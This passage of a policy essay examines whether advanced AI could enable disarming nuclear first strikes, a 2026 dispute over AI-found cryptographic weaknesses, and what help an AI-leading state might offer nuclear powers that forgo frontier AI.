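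A cyberattack may not need to succeed completely to threaten a deterrent. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks that AI tools for finding software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay the response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that a few minutes or hours of paralysis would give the attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons. Delay would also keep mobile launchers in their garages, where the attacker knows to look.

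The political scientist James Fearon gives the main reasons for doubt in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A state can physically disconnect ("air-gap") its command systems from outside networks. Where it must use radio, it can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Fearon also expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

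### Missile defence and cheap mass production

A better missile defence would make a first strike easier, as Gorbachev feared in the 1980s. Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's cost stays the same, the defender gains the advantage.

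That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. His figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest that even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of this work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to drop by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

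Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of parts also includes a lot of intellectual labour. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Paperwork and security clearances also add heavily to the cost of military products. Large savings are therefore plausible, but the tenfold figure depends on savings throughout the supply chain.

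Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the world at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to be sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million, and stopping a second missile launched from the same place at the same time would require many more. These numbers are less favourable to the victim of a first strike, which might have only a few scattered missiles left. But the essay cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, and rivals would see it being built.

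Fearon also notes that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities, and Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. These alternatives would preserve deterrence but frighten everyone more, so the stronger state has a reason to want its rival's missiles to keep working.

### Why an attacker might still hesitate

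Fearon objects more broadly that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and he does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance that they would all succeed. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. An attacker can improve those odds with spare weapons and sensors, but it can't test whether the spares would fail together. Fearon draws partly on Edward Geist, a researcher who argues that combining many kinds of sensor data may be computationally intractable when the defender uses enough decoys.

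Even a very effective strike might also leave too many warheads to justify launching it. If China has about 600 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would trust the claim enough to launch.

On this evidence, a deliberate AI-enabled first strike against a large, varied and well-run force looks unlikely for the foreseeable future, but small arsenals are less secure. According to the forum essay, the United States could probably not disarm China, which has its own AI industry, while states with few warheads and no such industry are much more exposed. But Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the same collection as Fearon's, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

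### Matching the help to the threat

The table lists help that might address each threat. Software assurance means checking that code does what it should and has no exploitable flaws. The times are rough judgements based on how long similar military work takes.

| Threat | Matching help | What it could expose | Time to take effect | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine detection | Quieting, advice on patrol habits, decoys | How well the helper can detect submarines, and how noisy the recipient's are | Months for new habits, a decade or more for new submarines | Poorly, if sensors keep improving |
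| Launcher tracking | Decoys, covered routes, more launchers | Little, if the recipient decides where to use them | One to several years | Fairly well, if the recipient keeps changing its patterns |
| Intrusion into command systems | Software assurance, backup communications | The recipient's code and network layout, or the helper's skill at finding flaws | Weeks or months for a review, years for new links | Poorly for software fixes, well for simple physical backups |
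| Missile defence | Decoys and other aids to penetration | How the helper's own defence works | Several years | Poorly, since the helper can alter its defence |
| Cheap mass production | Money or production methods for more launchers and decoys | Industrial knowledge with many other military uses | Years | Only while the helper keeps paying or sharing |

A general vulnerability review, in which outside experts look for weak points across the whole force, would be the most valuable help and the hardest to give. The recipient would give its rival a list of targets. The helper, like the United States with France in 1975, would risk revealing its own detection capabilities.

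AI offers a partial way around this for software. The helper could supply a flaw-finding program instead of a team of reviewers, and the recipient could run it in a sealed building on computers with no outside connection, so the helper would never see the code or the results. But the helper would be reluctant to give away its best program, because the recipient could also use it to find flaws in the helper's systems. The recipient, in turn, would worry that the helper had designed the program to skip certain flaws. The recipient could test the program by planting known flaws. If it found them all, the recipient would know that it worked, but not that it reported every flaw it found.

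Decoys and dispersal avoid most of these difficulties. A helper can explain general methods or pay for equipment without learning where the recipient will put it. Fearon describes an even simpler measure, in which a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, so that no AI can know the result before the order goes out. The same method could set patrol routes and the times at which launchers move. This advice can be published, as the principle of a weapon lock could be in the 1960s, and the recipient reveals nothing by following it. AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature.

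Submarine quieting is less promising when the helper is also the likely attacker. In the survival example, outside help raised each submarine's chance of surviving from 50% to 90%. If better sensors then reduced that chance by a tenth each year, it would return to 50% in about five and a half years, less time than a navy needs to design and build a new class of submarine. The recipient would keep needing new advice from the country whose sensors were causing the problem.

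Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is how fast AI advances compared with how fast other states adapt. He also distinguishes threats that rivals can see from threats they can't. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or undersea sensors and have time to respond, but American computers could suddenly get better at analysing existing satellite images without anyone outside noticing. Help against that kind of threat has to arrive before any public sign of danger, when a government will find it hardest to justify the expense.

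*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is pessimistic about states without their own AI. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time to develop AI and strengthen its forces, and that a state unable to use this time will eventually lose. If so, a single package of help would only postpone the problem for a restraining state. The argument probably underrates simple measures such as decoys and random movement, which cost little to renew. But for software and submarines, a restraining state would need either regular help or continued access to fairly advanced AI for defence.

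Withholding help also has dangers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened government might threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, relying on the damage to the world's climate to deter an attacker. Providing backup communications may persuade such a government that it does not need such schemes.

### One flaw in every unit

Launchers that run the same software can all fail together, because every copy contains the same mistakes. The simple survival formula assumes that they fail independently. If ten launchers each have a 20% chance of being unable to fire after an attack, and the causes are unrelated, such as separate mechanical faults, the chance of losing all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the cause is instead a flaw in their shared software, which the attacker has a 20% chance of having found, the chance of losing all ten is 20%. Inspecting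 launchers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 20% risk in both cases.

Running five launchers on one program and five on another would help. If the attacker has a 20% chance of finding a fatal flaw in each program, and the two searches are independent, the chance that all ten launchers fail drops to 4%. But the searches are unlikely to be independent, because an AI system good enough to break one program may well break the other. A different kind of backup is safer. Printed codes, for example, can't share a programming error with a digital system.

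Outside help can itself create a shared flaw. If a helper supplies the same radio or software update to every submarine, a fault in it could affect them all at once, even if the helper acts in good faith. The recipient can reduce this risk by fitting the new equipment to only part of its force and keeping the old system as a backup. It would then have to maintain two systems, which is a real burden for a small nuclear power.

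### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A flaw of this kind, affecting far more than one country's software, became public at the end of 2026. In September, Pimpale had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI-assisted mathematics might break public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

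In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so even correctly written software that relies on that mathematics has them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected.

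It is less clear what the government asked the companies to do. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request for a pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. But the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The agency may have asked the companies to halt one narrow line of research without considering this a slowdown of AI.

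The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people come to trust codes that survive attack, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her second point does not depend on her interests. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third group, perhaps in another country, could probably do the same. A pause might still give defenders some time to replace their systems, if nobody stole the work in the meantime.

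None of these sources says that the weaknesses affect any country's nuclear command system. The two may be connected, since American law counts systems for commanding military forces as national security systems, but this is an inference. Nuclear forces may rely more on secret keys distributed in advance, which a flaw in public-key encryption would not expose. More generally, Pruet and colleagues list codebreaking among the advances that could affect deterrence, because an enemy who can read or forge messages raises the risk of misperception and escalation.

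In this case the Americans shared the remedy but not the discovery. Anyone in Moscow or Beijing could read the advice to switch to post-quantum methods, which are already public. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. A few outsiders learned more, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common public-key systems, needed replacing. His advice resembles negative guidance because it identifies what is unsafe without explaining how to break it.

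Washington warned its rivals only because it could not warn American banks and software companies without warning everybody. A replacement also already existed. A flaw found only in Russian or Chinese command software would give Washington no such reason to disclose it, and intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The episode is therefore better evidence that rivals will share knowledge of flaws they have in common than that one will tell the other about flaws only the other has.

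A suspicious state might also fear a hidden weakness in the recommended replacement, as Pakistan feared a kill switch in American locks, though it could check the published mathematics or design its own version. On 30 November Anthropic published new findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. According to Goldwasser, the attack described there would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness is best measured by agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, rather than by faith in any single algorithm. Help in building systems that are easy to change would be more useful to a state that depends on a rival's advice than a recommendation of any particular algorithm.

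The timing would worry such a state most. VandeHei writes that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, while most of the world learned of it in December. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, and messages an enemy has already recorded will stay vulnerable after that. If the flaw had been in a rival's command links, the United States would have had months to exploit it before giving any warning. A recipient could ask to be told about such flaws as soon as the helper's own forces were, but it could not reliably check that this had happened.

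## What an AI power could offer a state that holds back

A state leading in AI that asked a nuclear-armed state to forgo frontier AI would be asking it to give up a possible means of protecting its weapons. The leading state could address this concern by pledging restraint, or it could offer, as part of the bargain, to help the other state make its weapons more likely to survive an attack. Researchers have examined restraint pledges in some detail but have published little on offers of help.

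### Existing proposals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists many ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some could begin soon, such as training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty or giving Congress more control over first strikes. Others are speculative, such as keeping many US AI chips in a country outside US control, which could seize them if the United States broke its word, or building "active shields", weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked. All of these measures restrict the United States, and none makes another state's nuclear forces harder to destroy.

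Such commitments are hard to believe, as Patell and Guest explain. A country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful might not care about penalties that look severe today, and its leaders or their aims might change. In their model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the value that government places on dominating its rival. If that value is $10 trillion, a $1 trillion deposit will not restrain it. Spending money in advance to show good intentions works even less well, because an aggressive government would gladly pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

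They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush a rival later. Their examples are limits on American AI systems and weapons. Help with a rival's submarines or command links would also fit this definition. The rival would find this help easier to verify than limits on AI, because it could inspect its own boats instead of having to rule out secret data centres across the United States. It still wouldn't know how well the US Navy could find those boats.

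The closest published idea comes from research on AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers secure devices built into AI hardware that could verify or enforce agreed rules on its use. It discusses a "sovereignty guarantee", under which a state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. A treaty could cover known dangers such as advanced missile defence, but it could not list inventions that do not exist yet, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor the leading state's whole research system.

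Aarne and Petrie also discuss guarantees that would preserve the balance of power by keeping any state from getting too far ahead in AI. In one version, the leader would share its best models with another state, which would run them privately on its own protected chips. The leader could not take the models back, and the chips would prevent the recipient from copying them or removing their safeguards.

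A state that holds back could use such a model to design decoys or search its command software for flaws. This would be survivability assistance, though Aarne and Petrie do not propose it for that purpose. The safeguards might also block military work unless the agreement allowed it, and the hardware may take several years to develop. A wary state would have to trust chips designed by or with its rival, and it might fear a kill switch in them, as Pakistan did with American locks.

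Governments would first need to agree on what they fear. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) suggests that nuclear-armed states could jointly identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. Such a list would help an AI power decide what assistance to offer, but each state would have to keep its entries from revealing its weak points.

The phrase "permissive action link for AI" sounds like the same proposal but refers to sharing tools that make AI systems safer. Jason Matheny, a former member of the US National Security Commission on AI, and the commission itself have used the comparison this way. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies it to China. The United States may want Chinese AI to be safe because an accident could hurt Americans too, which is also why it wanted Soviet warheads to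 have locks.

RAND warns that many safety tools can also make AI more capable. For example, a test that measures whether a model can help hackers could also help train it to do so. RAND therefore recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as how to report accidents, on which China already has rules. Safety tools are meant for countries building advanced AI, so a state that holds back has less use for them, and they would not make its missiles any harder to destroy.

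### Which states could receive help

The law is simplest for the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because Article I does not forbid helping them with anything short of nuclear weapons themselves. But they differ as candidates for help. The United States and China lead in AI, so they would more likely make offers than receive them, or limit their own AI together. Britain and France are American allies and worry more about losing American support than about an American attack.

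Russia is the clearest candidate for such help, since it has a large arsenal and little advanced AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplies computing power and models. But because Russia is already losing the AI race, its promise to stay out would be worth much less to the AI leader than a similar promise from China, which can do more to protect its own forces. In general, the states that most need help will often be those whose restraint is worth least to the leader. An AI leader might still want to help Russia, but mainly because a frightened nuclear power is dangerous.

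India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states covers all four, though its reach is open to legal argument. United Nations sanctions also forbid help with North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. All four states have small forces, so each weapon that survives an attack matters a great deal. India probably has the most to offer in return, because it has a large software industry and could become a serious AI developer.

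More than 180 countries have no nuclear deterrent to secure. Some, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and would benefit only indirectly if those became more secure. The rest would benefit more from defensive software, or from the guarantee Aarne and Petrie describe, a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten other states.

Leaving out non-nuclear states would be a serious mistake. South Korea, for example, has a strong technology industry and no nuclear weapons. If Pakistan received valuable military help for limiting its AI while South Korea received only a promise of restraint, South Koreans who want their own bomb would have a new argument for building one. A wider agreement would need to give non-nuclear states something of comparable value, perhaps access to AI for medicine and cyber defence.

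### Publish, advise, supply or tolerate

An AI leader could publish defensive knowledge, advise on systems the recipient builds itself, supply finished equipment, or stop opposing the recipient's own build-up. The times in the table are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Form of offer | Trust the recipient needs | Can the helper take it back? | Legal position | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
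| Publish | Little, since anyone can check the work | No | Easiest, if the material is not secret | Months to publish, longer to apply |
| Advise | Moderate, since questions can reveal weak points | It can end future advice, but the recipient keeps what it has learned | Possible for the five nuclear-weapon states within secrecy laws, doubtful for others | One to ten years |
| Supply | High, since equipment may hide a flaw | Often, by withholding parts or updates | Hardest, because export controls also apply | Several years or more |
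| Tolerate | Little | It can renew its opposition, but the new weapons remain | Easiest under Article I, because nothing changes hands | Immediate permission, years to build |

Publication works only for methods that stay useful when the enemy knows them. Cryptographers design codes on this principle, so that only the key has to be secret. Random patrol routes stay useful after publication, but particular decoys often don't, because an attacker can study the design and train software to recognise it. Publication can make restraint less frightening, but it can't reward it, because states that race ahead in AI can read the same papers as states that hold back.

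Advice can be a reward because the helper chooses who receives it and when. The recipient keeps control of the final design and can test it without the helper watching. This is probably the best form of help for a state that fears its helper. But it requires engineers on both sides who can talk to each other, and Washington has few such contacts left in Russia or China.

Equipment would arrive ready to use, but the recipient would depend on its supplier, as Britain has accepted with Trident. Supplying equipment makes more sense when the supplier is not the country the recipient fears. China could supply Russia with hardened computers, for example, much as Russia helped China with missile warning. The United States might even prefer this to a Russia that felt defenceless, though it would make Russia more dependent on China.

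Toleration has at least been discussed before. In September 2001, American newspapers reported that the Bush administration intended to tell China it would not object to a larger Chinese missile force, hoping to soften Beijing's opposition to American missile defence. The White House denied proposing such a trade. China has since expanded its arsenal without American agreement, so American tolerance probably would not have been worth much. It might be worth more to a country such as Pakistan, which is more exposed to American sanctions and export controls. However, building more weapons is an expensive way to become secure when each one is easy to find.

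### Comparing a pledge with help

The risk that an AI leader disarms a restraining state can be written as

A × D,

where A is the chance that the leader attacks and D is the chance that the attack destroys every weapon that could retaliate. A pledge is meant to lower A, while help lowers D.

Suppose the state's only nuclear weapons are on two submarines at sea, the chance of an attack over some period is 4%, and an attack has a 50% chance of destroying each submarine. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that an attack destroys both (D) is 50% × 50%, or 25%, and the risk is 1%. A pledge that halves the chance of attack reduces the risk to 0.5%. Help that cuts each submarine's chance of destruction from 50% to 10% reduces D to 1% and the risk to 0.04%. To reduce the risk as much, the pledge would have to make an attack 25 times less likely.

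The advantage shrinks if both boats share a flaw, such as a radio that the enemy can jam. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that an attacker can use this flaw to disable both boats at once.

| What the state receives | Risk if the boats are independent | Risk if they share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00% | 1.30% |
| A pledge | 0.50% | 0.65% |
| Help | 0.04% | 0.44% |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.22% |

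Help is still better than a pledge in this case, but it cuts the risk to a third instead of a twenty-fifth. The comparison is closer if the help itself introduces the flaw, because a state that accepted only the pledge would avoid the flaw and face a risk of 0.5%, compared with 0.44% with help. The pledge is better if the chance that the new equipment contains a usable flaw is above about 12%. Above about 24%, the state would be safer refusing the help even if it got no pledge. A recipient that suspects its supplier of planting a flaw could easily put the chance higher than that.

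These figures cover only the danger of being disarmed. An attack that fails to disarm the state could lead to nuclear retaliation, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. With independent boats and no offer, the chance of an attack that leaves at least one submarine able to retaliate is 4% × 75%, or 3%. The pledge cuts this to 1.5%. Help raises it to almost 4% if the leader is as likely to attack as before. To match the pledge on this measure, help must also lower the chance of attack from 4% to about 1.5%.

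Making retaliation more likely may well deter an attack, since a government that expects retaliation has much less reason to strike. But leaders who would accept a 75% chance of retaliation are already reckless, and some of them might accept 99%. Others might attack because they wrongly believe they have found both of the recipient's submarines, and an improvement they hadn't noticed would not deter them. The recipient may therefore want a hostile leader to know that its submarines have become harder to find, even if it keeps the details secret.

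The example also assumes that the pledge is equally reliable at all times. In practice, a pledge may matter most when D is high and a leader is tempted to break it, which is when it is least credible. Help is more useful then because it reduces the temptation. The risk in the table is lower with both a pledge and help than with either alone, whether or not the boats share a flaw, so a state with a choice should ask for both.

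### Objections to the bargain

Some Americans would object that the United States would be giving up part of its own protection. If a war with Russia began, Washington would want to destroy or intercept as many Russian missiles as possible, and more Americans would die because of any help it had given Moscow. If James Fearon is right that even advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-run nuclear force, the United States would lose little by helping a large nuclear power, which it could not have counted on disarming anyway. It would lose much more by helping North Korea, whose few missiles it may be able to stop, and it is hard to imagine an American president making Pyongyang such an offer.

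Pledges of restraint face a similar objection. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be restraining itself for its own benefit, to make a preventive war less likely. They add that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. But designing one's own forces for stability is easier to defend in Congress than paying to improve a rival's forces.

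The recipient worries that the helper could stop helping after it has closed its own AI laboratories and its best researchers have left. By then, the recipient may be unable to catch up. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in a promise to leave nuclear deterrents alone, because the lagging state would be far behind in technology and wealth by the time an unforeseen threat appeared. They think lagging states may prefer to use their bargaining power while they still have it, to demand limits on the leader or a share of its technology.

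The two sides could reduce this danger by exchanging help and restraint in stages. The leader might first explain how to protect command links, and the recipient might then accept a one-year limit on training large models. The recipient would keep its researchers employed on smaller systems so that it could resume training large ones if the leader broke off the exchange. Its restraint would be less complete, but without the ability to resume, it could not punish the leader for cheating.

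It is hard to make such an exchange secure for both sides. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. That would suit an AI leader that wants to enforce restraint, but the recipient wants help that nobody can withdraw. A compromise would be to make basic protections such as backup communications and methods of concealment permanent, but to provide the leader's newest defensive AI only while the recipient continues to show restraint.

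The leader could give the recipient more leverage by keeping some of its own AI chips on the recipient's territory, a variant of the deposit that Patell and Guest describe. The leader would use the chips remotely, and the recipient could destroy them if it came under attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a leader with powerful AI might be able to take back its property by force, and that the deposit might become trivial to the leader as it grew richer.

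Even secure weapons would not fully preserve the recipient's position. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a much stronger state could avoid a nuclear confrontation by demanding small concessions one at a time, none of them worth a war. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy gave a reason to doubt that this would always work. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington still has limited influence over Moscow on matters Russian leaders consider vital. Survivability assistance could therefore protect a state from conquest but leave it poorer and less influential than it would have been with advanced AI.

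A state that feels safe from attack may also become more aggressive. In 1999, a year after testing nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the line of control in Kashmir and started a limited war with India. Russia invaded Ukraine while relying on its nuclear weapons to discourage Western intervention. Both acted without American help, so more survivable forces might make little difference to their behaviour. But a helper cannot be sure of this, and it would struggle to explain to Ukraine why it was strengthening Russia's deterrent. It could delay the offer until a war had ended, though the fear of a disarming strike may be greatest during the war.

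Neighbours could respond by building up their own forces. If the United States made Pakistan's weapons harder to find, India might buy more sensors and missiles to restore its chance of destroying them, and China might react to the Indian build-up. The leader could offer the same help to India and Pakistan together, or publish it. It could also favour hiding existing weapons over adding new ones, since a better-hidden launcher does not increase the number of warheads that can reach an Indian city. India might still object, because a launcher that survives an Indian attack can be fired afterwards.

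Article VI of the NPT also obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and many non-nuclear states already complain that the nuclear powers ignore this duty. Helping to keep arsenals effective for decades would strengthen their case. A partial answer is that better-protected forces can be smaller. In the first survival example, better concealment made two submarines as reliable a deterrent as seven. The helper could ask for a limit on warheads in return. The answer is weak without such a limit, and it does not justify an offer to tolerate a build-up.

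### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

A state that fears disarmament could try to stop the leader's AI project instead of protecting its own weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Each government would expect this and so would not try.

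The threat's one clear advantage for a state that nobody will help is that it does not require the leader's agreement. It could also protect a country against AI-enabled dangers other than a disarming strike, such as economic domination. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states could reliably eliminate a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that appeared harmless, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

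They add that this caution might fail if leaders thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This would be most likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

A state that holds back would have particular trouble making the threat work. Without frontier AI, it would probably be worse at breaking into well-defended computers and at judging how close the leader was to success. A state with no nuclear weapons could threaten very little. A nuclear-armed one could threaten the data centres with missiles, but the leader might doubt that it would start a nuclear war to stop an AI project.

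Mueller mentions that the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to reassure its rivals, but notes that this would be difficult because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Like survivability assistance, this approach would have the leader give up some of its own security so that others can hurt it if necessary. But sabotaging the infrastructure is useful only before the leader's project succeeds. In a crisis, a state that relies on sabotage therefore has a reason to act early, perhaps on a false report, while a state with two well-hidden submarines can wait to find out whether the report is true.
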